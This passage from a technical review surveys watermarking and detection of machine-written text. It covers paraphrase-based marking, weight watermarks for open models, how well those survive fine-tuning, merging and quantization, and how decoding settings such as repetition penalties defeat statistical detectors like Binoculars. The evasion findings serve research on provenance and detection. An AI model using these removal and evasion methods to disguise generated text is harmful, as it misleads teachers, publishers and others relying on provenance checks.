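This second reply is convincing where nobody gains from removing the mark, for example when a company wants to keep its own models' output out of its training data. It is much less convincing for exams or fraud, where the people a checker most wants to catch have the strongest reason to rewrite. Honest users edit too, and OpenAI's test shows that replacing one word in ten hides the mark in many passages.

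### Adding a watermark to existing text

Rewriting can also add a watermark to text that never had one. When a model with a watermark in its decoding loop paraphrases the text, the new wording carries the mark. A deployer can use this to mark output from a model whose decoding loop it can't change. Publishers could use it to trace copies of their books or to look for signs that someone has trained a model on them.

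Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, found that the method works well on books and Wikipedia articles. In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters paraphrased a page of *A Christmas Carol* using Gumbel-max watermarking. The watermark test gave a p-value of about 1 in 60,000, and the paraphrase scored 0.90 on an automatic measure of similar meaning, where 1 is identical. But the paraphrase replaced Scrooge's pun on "gravy" and "grave" with a remark about gristle and flesh, and it dropped the crumb of cheese from his list. An author might well object to such changes, even though they barely lower the similarity score.

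Long documents need to go through the model in pieces. When Fernandez and colleagues gave it whole 4,000-token excerpts, it tended to summarise, and the output was only 70% as long as the original. With 500-token pieces and some earlier text as context, the output kept 86% of the length and had a far stronger watermark. The output kept less of the original meaning in other languages than in English. At the highest temperature tested on Wikipedia, the similarity score was 0.95 for English but 0.84 for Russian, though the measure may be less accurate outside English.

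Code is much harder, because a paraphrased program still has to work. The team rewrote 1,138 short Python programs with Gumbel-max and ran each program's tests. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Llama model | Temperature | Programs that passed their tests | Passing programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.4 | 16% | 29% |
| 8 billion | 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
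| 8 billion | 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| 8 billion | 1.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 | 90% | 0% |

Even in the 8-billion-parameter model's most detectable setting, only about one program in five both worked and tested positive for the watermark. The largest model wrote reliable code, but it put so much probability on one token at each step that there was almost no room for a watermark.

A trained classifier can replace the keyed count. In *Robust Multi-Bit Text Watermark with LLM-Based Paraphrasers*, Xu et al. (2025) encode a binary message by alternating between two small paraphrasing models, sentence by sentence, and use a classifier to decode it. They report an AUROC above 99.99% and say the watermark withstands word substitution and paraphrasing. As with a post hoc detector, anyone who uses the classifier has to measure its false positive rate on text similar to what they will check.

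### Human writing that a model has proofread

Even proofreading with an AI model can add a watermark, and the writer may not realise it. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, warned that Claude's marks can appear on human writing it has edited. 樊 reports that OpenAI watermarks the output even when a user asks only to polish a sentence or two.

A detector can find the mark only if the model had a choice of words in enough places. Suppose a model returns a 700-token essay in which it had an even choice between two words at 50 places and no choice elsewhere. With Gumbel-max, the expected score is 25 above chance and the standard deviation is about 26, so the detector will usually miss the mark. With 150 such places, the expected score is 2.8 standard deviations above chance, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag the essay more than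 half the time.

That 1% doesn't protect the student, because it applies only to texts without the watermark, and this essay has it. The detector correctly finds the watermark, but the teacher would be wrong to conclude from it that the student didn't write the essay. Li told 樊 that token-level watermarks can't distinguish AI writing from AI polishing, so the teacher would need other evidence, such as the student's earlier drafts.

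## Marking open-weight models through their weights

The deployer of an open-weight model can replace the sampler, the software that draws words using the model's scores. A provider who wants marked text therefore has to put the mark in the model's weights. The provider changes the weights so that the scores favour words chosen with a secret key, and an ordinary sampler then produces marked text.

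Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) set out the requirements for such a weight watermark in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Like a sampling watermark, it should be detectable, preserve text quality, survive edits and be hard for outsiders to notice. They worry less about forgery, because anyone with the model can make it write harmful text that carries a genuine watermark. A positive result therefore links the text to the model, not to the company that released it.

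They also added a requirement, durability: the mark should still work after someone has changed the model. Four kinds of change are common:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.
- Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of related models, for example by averaging them, to combine their skills.
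- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as mathematics problems. A cheap version called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that existing marks mostly survived quantization and pruning, but none reliably survived merging and fine-tuning. Quantization and pruning are designed to keep a model's output the same, which also preserves the mark, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the output.

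### Training a model to imitate a watermark

In 2024, Gu and colleagues introduced distillation as a way to build a watermark into a model's weights. The provider runs a "teacher" copy of the model with a sampling watermark and trains a "student" copy to imitate it. In one version, the teacher writes many marked texts and the student trains on them. In the other, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities at every token. The provider then releases the student and checks texts with the test for the teacher's watermark, such as a count of green tokens.

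The student has to learn an arbitrary rule from examples. If the green list depends only on the previous token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs at most 100,000 lists. If it depends on the previous two, there are 10 billion possible pairs, far more than the training text can cover. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled green list with a two-token window had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

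Even with a one-token window, the student copied a weak mark imperfectly. The AUROC was 0.99 for the teacher but 0.84 for the student. Doubling the bonus for green tokens raised the student's AUROC to 0.99, but it also raised the text's perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how badly another model predicts the text, and a higher value usually means less natural text.

### Adding secret noise to the weights

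Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, change the model without training. For each token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number Δ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They add it to the token's bias, a constant that the model's last layer adds to that token's score. The random numbers stay the same in every context and together form the secret key. With σ = 0.6, a typical Δ multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 1.8.

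The detector adds up the numbers for all the distinct tokens in a text. If a text has n distinct tokens and no connection to the key, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ√n, so

z = Σ Δ(x) / (σ√n)

follows the standard bell curve. Marked text tends to score higher, because the model favours tokens with positive numbers. If the model always chooses among very many equally likely tokens, the chosen token's number averages σ², and z averages σ√n. For σ = 0.6 and 100 distinct tokens, that is 6, far above the 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. Real text leaves the model less choice and scores lower.

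A deployer could find and delete the biases this design relies on. As Xue and colleagues point out, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models normally have no biases in their last layer, so the provider would have to add them.

GaussMark, by Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, avoids this by adding noise to weights that the model already has. Gloaguen and colleagues give its test as

z = s · g / (σ‖g‖),

where s is the list of secret changes and σ is their standard deviation. The gradient, g, shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise the log-probability of the text. The dot product s · g multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. A high z means that the secret changes make this text more probable, which is what we would expect if the marked model wrote it. For unrelated text, z follows the standard bell curve. Unlike a count of green tokens, this test requires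 the checker to run the model on the text.

### Changing the final layer

A model's final layer multiplies an internal summary of the text so far, called the hidden state, by a large matrix to produce the scores. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a second matrix to this one. It has the effect of three steps:

1. It transforms the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings have similar values.
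2. It uses the result to select from 254 green lists, often blending several.
3. It raises the scores of the tokens on the selected lists.

A paraphrase tends to select similar lists, which should help the mark survive rewording.

OpenStamp's detector divides each token's probability under the marked model by its probability under the original, takes the logarithm and averages the results over the text. In the weather example, a bonus of 1 for "grey" and "damp" raises "grey" from 25% to 43% and lowers "overcast" from 50% to 32%. "Grey" then scores 0.55 and "overcast" −0.45. The score averages about 0.12 when the marked model generates the word and about −0.12 when the original does. A token that is certain under both models scores 0, so it adds no random variation, whereas it would in a simple count.

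This test also requires the checker to run the model. No formula gives the false positive rate, because people and other models produce different scores, so the checker has to set the threshold using samples of unmarked text.

Much of OpenStamp's advantage on unedited text seems to come from its test rather than its mark. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the same test to older marks on Llama 2 7B, detection at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 74% to 92% for GaussMark, and from 97% to 100% for both the distilled green list and the biases of Christ and colleagues.

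The provider also has to keep the original final layer secret. Anyone who has both the original and the marked layer can subtract one from the other and recover the mark, so OpenStamp can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

### Training the mark and the model together

In distillation, the model must learn a fixed watermarking rule. OpenMark, the text watermark in Xue and colleagues' OpenMarkX platform, lets the rule change along with the model. They first released it as PRO.

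1. A text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, reads the last ten words.
2. A small network uses those numbers to give every token in the vocabulary a value between −1 and 1. The teacher adds a multiple of these values to its scores.
3. The student learns to match the teacher. At the same time, the small network shifts towards values that the student finds easier to learn.
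4. Penalties prevent the network from setting every value to zero, which would be easiest to learn, or from always favouring the same tokens.

The detector averages the small network's values for the tokens in a text. The provider keeps that network secret and sets the threshold using human writing.

The threshold depends on text length, because averages vary more in short texts. On the model Granite-4.2-3B, a threshold set for 200-token texts would wrongly flag 8% of 50-token human texts and 22% of 25-token ones. With a separate threshold for each length and a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenMark detected 30% of marked texts at 25 tokens, 72% at 50 and 94% at 100.

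Xue and colleagues also try to make the mark durable. They generate text that favours the wrong tokens and use it to find the change in the weights that would erase the mark fastest. They then train the model so that a small step in that direction weakens the mark less. During ordinary fine-tuning, a marked model's weights moved in this direction 160 to 440 times as strongly as expected by chance, which suggests that the direction was relevant to defend.

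### Durability of the older marks

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 2 7B, changed it, and had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens for each test. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. "Sequence mark" is Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark, which uses a long sequence of random numbers.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | Distilled sequence mark | Secret biases | GaussMark |
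|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 77–78% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 98–100% | 76–89% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| LoRA on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 47% | 95% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
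| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |

Each test used 100 texts, so rates near 50% have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The differences between marks are therefore less certain than the large drops.

The secret biases did well under merging because the original model had no biases, so an equal merge by this method kept the whole pattern at 71% of its strength. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights and left little of any mark.

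The rates for mathematics fine-tuning come from general news text, but Gloaguen and colleagues found much weaker marks when the fine-tuned model wrote about mathematics. Testing a specialised model on general prompts could therefore overestimate how detectable the mark is in the text the model was built to write.

Training a model on more marked text helps the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green list into a GPT-2 model with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter distillation. Training the model on the teacher's marked probabilities from the start gave 57% after fine-tuning on web text and 91% after fine-tuning on mathematics, where the shorter distillation gave 48%. Such training would be expensive for a provider to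 repeat on a large model.

### How far the newer designs improve on them

Xue and colleagues compared OpenMark with three distilled marks on Llama 3 8B. They used 200-token texts and a false positive rate of 1%, which is stricter than the 5% used by Gloaguen and colleagues.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best older mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 77–86% | 84% |
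| Quantization to 4 bits | 79–91% | 81–83% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 84–89% | 78–80% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 17% | 12% |

OpenMark roughly doubled detection after merging and mathematics fine-tuning, but it still missed most of the texts. Retraining the detector to fit the changed model raised detection only from 28% to 34% after the merge and from 17% to 29% after the longer mathematics training, because most of the mark had disappeared from the text.

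As with GPT-2, more marked training data made the mark more durable. After 1,500 steps of mathematics training, the detection rate was 29% for the model trained on 32 million marked tokens and 72% for the one trained on 160 million, at a false positive rate of 5%. But the additional data also made the text less natural, raising perplexity from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model.

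In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) focus on merging. At each training step, they mix the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, then adjust the marked model so that the mixture imitates the watermarked teacher. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a green-list watermark and a 1% false positive rate.

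| Model and type of text | Standard distillation | Merge training |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model, English | 99% | 98% |
| After German fine-tuning, German | 14% | 17% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning, mathematics | 21% | 24% |
| Equal merge of the two fine-tuned models, German | 22% | 70% |
| Equal merge of the two fine-tuned models, mathematics | 8% | 53% |
| Equal merge of the two fine-tuned models, English | 35% | 47% |

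Merge training barely protected the mark from fine-tuning alone, but merging two fine-tuned models restored much of it. Fine-tuning on German and on mathematics probably moves the weights in different directions, so averaging cancels part of each change, and merge training has prepared the mark to survive dilution.

How much merge training helps depends on the mark and the model. Scharff and colleagues merged a distilled Gumbel-max model equally with its unmarked original. Detection fell from 88% to about 7% with standard distillation but was about 88% with merge training. For a green-list mark on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, detection after the same kind of merge was 27% with standard distillation and only 45% with merge training. Detection of GaussMark, which their method doesn't yet cover, fell from 89% to 34% on Llama.

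Marking the model also reduced its ability somewhat. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 85.0% to 82.5% with standard distillation and to 81.9% with merge training.

Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with 200-token texts on news prompts and a false positive rate of 1%. Detection stayed at or near 100% after quantization. In a longer test, LoRA fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text made OpenStamp and the other marks harder to detect, but OpenStamp was still detected more reliably than the others.

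They also used LoRA to teach the models to follow instructions. Detection on news text stayed at 100% for Llama, but on instruction-following answers it fell to 70% for Llama and 45% for Mistral. The secret biases did about as well on Llama (71%) and better on Mistral (59%). This test also favoured OpenStamp, because the LoRA training didn't change the final layer, which contains its mark. Full fine-tuning would change that layer too.

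An ordinary user could not merge an OpenStamp model with its unmarked original because the provider has to keep the original secret. A user could more realistically merge fine-tuned versions of the marked model, each of which would start with the mark in its final layer. Bakshi and colleagues' main durability tests cover fine-tuning and quantization, so the effect of such merges is uncertain.

The newer designs improve on the marks that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, but each team tested its own design. The teams also used different models and false positive rates, and their baselines differ. For example, after an equal merge, the distilled green list was still detected in 50% of texts in Gloaguen and colleagues' test but in only 30% in Xue and colleagues' test, both at a false positive rate of 5%. An outside test of all the designs on one current model would be much more informative.

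### Rewording the text

Rewording the text is a separate problem from changing the model, and the results again depend on the test. Bakshi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B paraphrase texts from the marked Llama model. Their detector found OpenStamp in 91% of the paraphrases, compared with 60% for a distilled green list. Without the step that matches similar meanings, it found OpenStamp in 76%.

Xue and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5-9B to paraphrase texts from Llama 3 8B. After one round, OpenMark was detectable in 32% of texts and a distilled green list in 25%. After three rounds, the rates were 17% and 12%. The gap between OpenStamp's 91% and OpenMark's 32% is weak evidence about which mark is better, because a distilled green list scored 60% in the OpenStamp study and 25% in the OpenMark study, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

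### Changing the decoding settings

Lowering the temperature or using greedy decoding should harm a weight watermark much less than a sampling watermark, because the mark is already in the scores that the deployer's software receives.

Lowering the temperature also enlarges the bonus the mark has added to the scores. A bonus of 1 multiplies a green token's odds by 2.7 at a temperature of 1, and by 7.4 at 0.5. Lower temperatures leave fewer open choices, but the mark has more influence on those that remain.

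Xue and colleagues tested OpenMark on Llama 3 8B with 200-token texts, keeping the same detector and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Decoding | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 89% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 85% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 89% |
| Temperature 1 | 92% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 90% |

OpenStamp did even better in Bakshi and colleagues' test, with a detection rate of 100% under both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. MarkTune's rates were also steady across temperatures.

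Some weight watermarks behave differently. Bakshi and colleagues tried to reproduce a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model and its detector together, rewarding the model for detectable text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99% of greedy output but only 25% of sampled output. In the greedy text, 58% of three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3% for OpenStamp.

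Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiments changed the weights rather than the decoding settings, so there is less evidence on how decoding changes affect GaussMark, the secret biases and distilled marks. The OpenMark and OpenStamp tests don't cover token bans, repetition penalties, backtracking or strict output formats. A ban on a few words should leave the mark in the remaining words, while a strict format should weaken it much as it weakens a sampling watermark. No weight watermark is safe from every decoding loop, because a deployer can write a logits processor that changes the scores in any way.

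Weight watermarks have an advantage for applications that compare several answers to the same prompt. The software still uses ordinary random numbers to sample each token, so the answers can differ.

### What the "unremovable" theorems assume

Christ and colleagues define removal as a game. A provider marks a model and gives it to an adversary, who knows the method but not the key. The adversary wins by producing a model that has no detectable mark and is close to the original in quality. A mark is unremovable if every efficient adversary has a negligible chance of winning.

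Christ and colleagues treat the last layer's biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token. Adding the mark moves the point a distance proportional to √n. The most direct way to remove the mark is to move the point back towards the original, but the adversary doesn't know the direction. With so many dimensions, a random step makes hardly any progress in a particular direction. The proof shows that the adversary would have to move the point nearly √n times as far as the provider did. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, though a logarithmic factor in the exact result makes the ratio smaller.

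In experiments on the model OPT-6.7B with texts of about 300 tokens, their strongest attack cut detection to 50% only when it had lowered the quality score to 0 out of 100. But the theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The adversary doesn't know the original.** The proof assumes that, after seeing the marked model, the adversary's best guesses about the original form a bell curve centred on the marked version. This fails if the provider has published the unmarked weights. It also fails for a model that normally has no biases in its last layer, because everyone then knows that the original values were zero.
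- **Distance measures quality.** The proof treats a model far from the original biases as a bad model. If another set of biases produces equally good text, the adversary can move far away without losing quality.
- **The adversary changes only the last layer's biases.** Christ and colleagues argue informally that wider changes wouldn't help, but they leave a proof for later work. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights.
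- **The text has enough entropy.** Sampling watermarks have the same requirement.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that after only 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection of the secret biases fell from 98% to 24%, while perplexity improved slightly, from 7.5 to 7.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover fine-tuning, but it means that "unremovable" has a much narrower meaning in the proof than in ordinary use.

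Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, find some of these assumptions hard to verify, especially the assumption that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. They propose drawing new random changes to the scores at every token. The changes are Gaussian noise plus a small shift, up or down, for a hidden group of k tokens.

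The argument is that removing the mark requires learning the hidden group, which is hard because the changes look almost like pure noise. If an unproven conjecture in computer science holds, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the changes from noise with fewer than roughly k² samples. The result also requires k to be far smaller than the square root of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, k² must be far below 100,000, so the guarantee covers only a limited number of samples. The guarantee also fails if the conjecture is false.

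The further assumption that the adversary lacks the secret key used to generate the random changes matters more for open-weight models. The adversary may still see the marked probabilities and change the model. A downloaded model has fixed weights, but this design needs new secret changes for every token. Something on the deployer's machine would have to generate them without letting the deployer see or skip them, the problem weight watermarks were supposed to solve.

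Neither theorem protects against someone rewording the finished text with another model. Xue and colleagues similarly accept that no weight watermark can survive every possible change, since users can overwrite the weights completely.

### Whether developers use weight watermarks

Researchers, not the models' developers, added the marks in all of these studies. The studies report no major open-weight release of 2025 or 2026 whose developer built in such a mark, but a developer could mark a model without announcing it.

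Bakshi and colleagues have published marked versions of four popular open models, along with their code. These can help other researchers test OpenStamp, but they offer little protection because the unmarked originals are already public. A developer who wants that protection has to add the mark before the model's first release.

Developers may also use "watermark" to mean a way to prove ownership of a model. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to understand a private vocabulary in addition to its normal one. The owner can then send a suspected copy a question in the private vocabulary and check the response. In a test with Qwen3-8B, this still worked on every fixed test question after fine-tuning on a sentiment task. But the owner needs access to the suspected model's input layer, and the method can't show whether the model wrote a particular text.

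Someone checking a text should therefore ask the model's developer whether that exact version carries a text watermark, and who can test for it.

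## Judging unmarked text with statistical and trained detectors

When a text carries no mark, or nobody will share the key, a checker needs a post hoc detector. Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a reference language model. Trained detectors learn the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples. The decoding loop affects both because it determines how often a model writes an unlikely word.

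### Measuring predictability

The simplest statistical detector runs a text through a reference model and averages the log-probabilities of its tokens. Machine text usually scores higher than human text, because models tend to pick probable words. But a standard legal clause also scores high, whoever wrote it, and a machine-written text on an obscure subject can score low.

Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by comparing the text with what the reference model itself would have written at each point. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, give its score as

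z = (Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) − μ) / σ,

where p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. To find μ and σ, the detector redraws every token many times from the reference model's probabilities, always keeping the real text that precedes it. μ is the average sum for the redrawn tokens, and σ is the standard deviation. A high z means that the text contains more of the probable words than the reference model would have drawn by chance.

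In the weather example, the log-probabilities range from −0.69 for "overcast" to −3.91 for "sugary", with an average of −1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.70. "Overcast" is 0.8 standard deviations above average and "damp" is 1.8 below. The table shows the average z for 200 tokens if the model gives these same probabilities at every step and the detector uses the same model as its reference.

| Decoding | Average z over 200 tokens |
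|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | +11.4 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | +6.7 |
| Temperature 0.5 | +6.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | +3.5 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | +1.1 |
| Unchanged | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | −6.4 |
| "overcast" banned | −11.4 |

Text sampled from a model's unchanged probabilities scores zero on average, by definition. In tests by Guo, Wang and colleagues, human text averaged −0.3 and machine text 1.4. So the detector mostly picks up settings that favour probable words, and a setting that favours improbable words can push the score of machine text below that of human text. Lowering the temperature weakens a sampling watermark but makes unmarked text easier to detect.

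Binoculars, another widely used method, needs two related reference models with the same vocabulary. It adds up how surprising the text is to one model, then divides by how surprising that model would find the other's predictions at the same points:

B = Σ −log q(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) / Σ Σ −r(v | x₍<ᵢ₎) log q(v | x₍<ᵢ₎).

Here q and r are the probabilities from the two models, and the inner sum in the denominator runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

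### Learning from labelled examples

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a trained detector that anyone can download. They trained it on 1.55 million English texts, half human and half machine-written. DeBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, converts up to 512 tokens into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network uses these numbers to classify the text as human or machine-written. Training adjusts both parts to reduce mistakes on the labelled texts.

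Nobody specifies which features the detector should use. Mady and colleagues supplied 30 statistics of their own, such as sentence length and punctuation density, but these lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate in all four comparisons. Cleaning each text before scoring it worked better. The software replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and deletes invisible characters, so these disguises no longer affect the result.

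The main test used RAID, a public benchmark whose organisers keep the labels of 672,000 test texts secret. The detector caught 96.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 99.0% at 5%. It caught 89.6% of paraphrased texts at the 1% false positive rate.

These conditions were favourable because RAID sets a separate threshold for each kind of writing, using human examples of that kind, which a checker may not have. When Mady and colleagues fixed one threshold in advance, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of human and machine texts judged correctly) was 99.7% on answers to questions but 83.5% on summaries, translations and paraphrases. Most of the machine-written training texts came from models current in 2023, and only 43,059 of the 1.55 million texts exposed the detector to newer ones.

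### The rare words that truncation removes

People sometimes choose words that top-k and top-p sampling would exclude from their shortlists. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted how many of the writers' tokens each sampling setting would have ruled out.

| Setting | Human tokens ruled out |
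|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

In human-written text, the median token ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few tokens ranked very low. These low-ranked tokens tend to carry the meaning of a sentence. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, allowing only the ten most likely tokens (top-k with k = 10) ruled out 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

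If the model could not have produced 8% of the tokens in human text, a human passage of 200 tokens contains about 16 such tokens. A checker who knew the exact model, prompt and settings could use any one of these to prove that the model had not written the passage in that form. Checkers hardly ever know all this, so detectors look for a general shortage of rare words.

Simple classifiers can easily detect that shortage. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and trained classifiers on only two measures of each text, its average log-probability under a reference model and the variety of its word sequences. The average AUROC was about 0.97. Looser truncation lowered it, from 0.978 at a top-p of 0.6 to 0.935 at 0.95. A classifier trained only on text from GPT-2, released in 2019, still reached 0.949 on newer models, almost the same as classifiers trained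 on those models' own text. This suggests that the signal comes largely from how software picks words, which the models have in common.

If truncation causes the signal, sampling rules that admit more rare words should weaken it. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with rules that set a minimum probability for each word instead of limiting the number of candidate words. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC fell by up to 0.16 compared with top-p. For GPT-2, the results were mixed, and one rule that excluded fewer human words made the text slightly easier to detect. Truncation is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

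Text that is harder to detect isn't necessarily better. Contrastive search produced some of the least detectable texts in the study, but human raters gave its output an average of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for human writing.

### Detection under 37 decoding configurations

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested detectors on text generated under 37 sampling configurations. They took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from RAID and had Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each text under each configuration. One configuration was plain sampling, and the other 36 covered six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p and two less common truncation methods.

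The detectors tested were two statistical methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and a trained classifier based on RoBERTa, a predecessor of DeBERTa. Both statistical methods had the best possible reference models, because they used the generating model and its assistant version. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Decoding | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 |
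| Top-k from 10 to 100 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Top-k of 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Temperatures from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Temperatures above 1 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.17–0.37 |
| Weakest repetition penalty | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Next four repetition penalties | 0.02 | 0.32–0.52 |

The AUROC of the Binoculars detector fell from near-perfect to almost zero when a single penalty changed, meaning it nearly always scored machine texts as more human than human ones. The scores still separate the two groups, but in the wrong order, so the usual threshold would miss almost every machine text.

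Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold, to flag text that is too surprising, would fix this for Binoculars. It would do little for Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores for human and machine text are thoroughly mixed under the weakest penalty (AUROC 0.44). It also wouldn't help at intermediate settings, such as a top-k of 1,000, where Binoculars' scores overlap too.

A repetition penalty has such a large effect because, after a few sentences, the tokens it penalises include "the", "of" and the comma. The software then picks words to which the reference model assigns low probability, because that model doesn't apply the penalty. With the weakest penalty, the average perplexity was 108, compared with 38 for plain sampling and 14 for human text.

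Perplexity only partly explains the failures, however. Detection fell most consistently as the reference model's average entropy rose, with correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT, compared with −0.46 and −0.61 for perplexity. Odd words make the reference models' next-word predictions less certain and more different from each other. Both methods treat such differences as a sign of human writing.

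High temperatures and strong penalties often produced nonsense, so a reader would notice much of the text that the detectors missed. The study also used only one small model, and a penalty may degrade the text of larger models less. But detection also suffered at less extreme settings. At the settings that brought the variety of vocabulary closest to human writing, Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92 under three kinds of truncation. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can have a low detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

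### Training on more settings

The RoBERTa classifier also failed on settings it had not seen, but training it on a mixture of settings largely solved the problem. The table gives its accuracy. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Settings used for the training text | Accuracy on top-p text | Accuracy on penalised text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 93% | 65% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 96% |
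| Plain sampling | 87% | 99% |
| All settings mixed | 96% | 98% |

A similar remedy did not work for the statistical methods. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the main reference model with an average over all 37 configurations, Binoculars' AUROC under the weakest penalty rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, had already exposed the same weakness. It contains more than 6 million machine-generated texts from eleven models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Of the large benchmarks that Dubois and colleagues reviewed, only RAID varied the decoding settings. It used greedy decoding and ordinary sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty. Detectors identified greedy text more easily than sampled text, and the penalty made both harder to identify.

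By 2026, the result for penalties had reversed with DeBERTa-ConPara. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 97.6% of RAID's penalised texts and 96.0% of the others. Penalised texts were also easier to catch in all seven of the other versions that Mady and colleagues tested. Sampled text was still harder to catch than greedy text, with detection rates of 94.9% and 98.3%.

The training data probably explains much of this, because it included text very similar to the test text. About 399,000 of the machine texts came from the public part of RAID, which contains penalised text from the same models at the same penalty strength as the test.

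The comparison also slightly overstates the advantage. RAID applies penalties only to open models, while the text without a penalty includes output from Cohere's models, which the detector caught least often. The detection rates for individual models imply that it caught about 96.8% of the open models' text without a penalty, so roughly half of the 1.6-point gap comes from this difference in models.

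Together, the two studies are good evidence that training can remove the weakness for penalties the detector has seen, but much weaker evidence about new combinations of settings. More training data of the same kind can also reduce detection on other text. When Mady and colleagues trained on all of RAID's public data, about six times as many texts as before, detection on RAID rose by half a percentage point. On MAGE, another benchmark, it fell from 92.0% to 88.6% at a 1% false positive rate.

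Training a classifier on more varied machine text also does not help it recognise unfamiliar human writing. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles in their test with human news from other outlets, the accuracy of the classifier trained on all settings fell to an average of 72%. If half of the test texts were human and the classifier still recognised the machine texts as well as before, it wrongly flagged about half of the new articles as machine-written.

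### Concentrating on the least likely words

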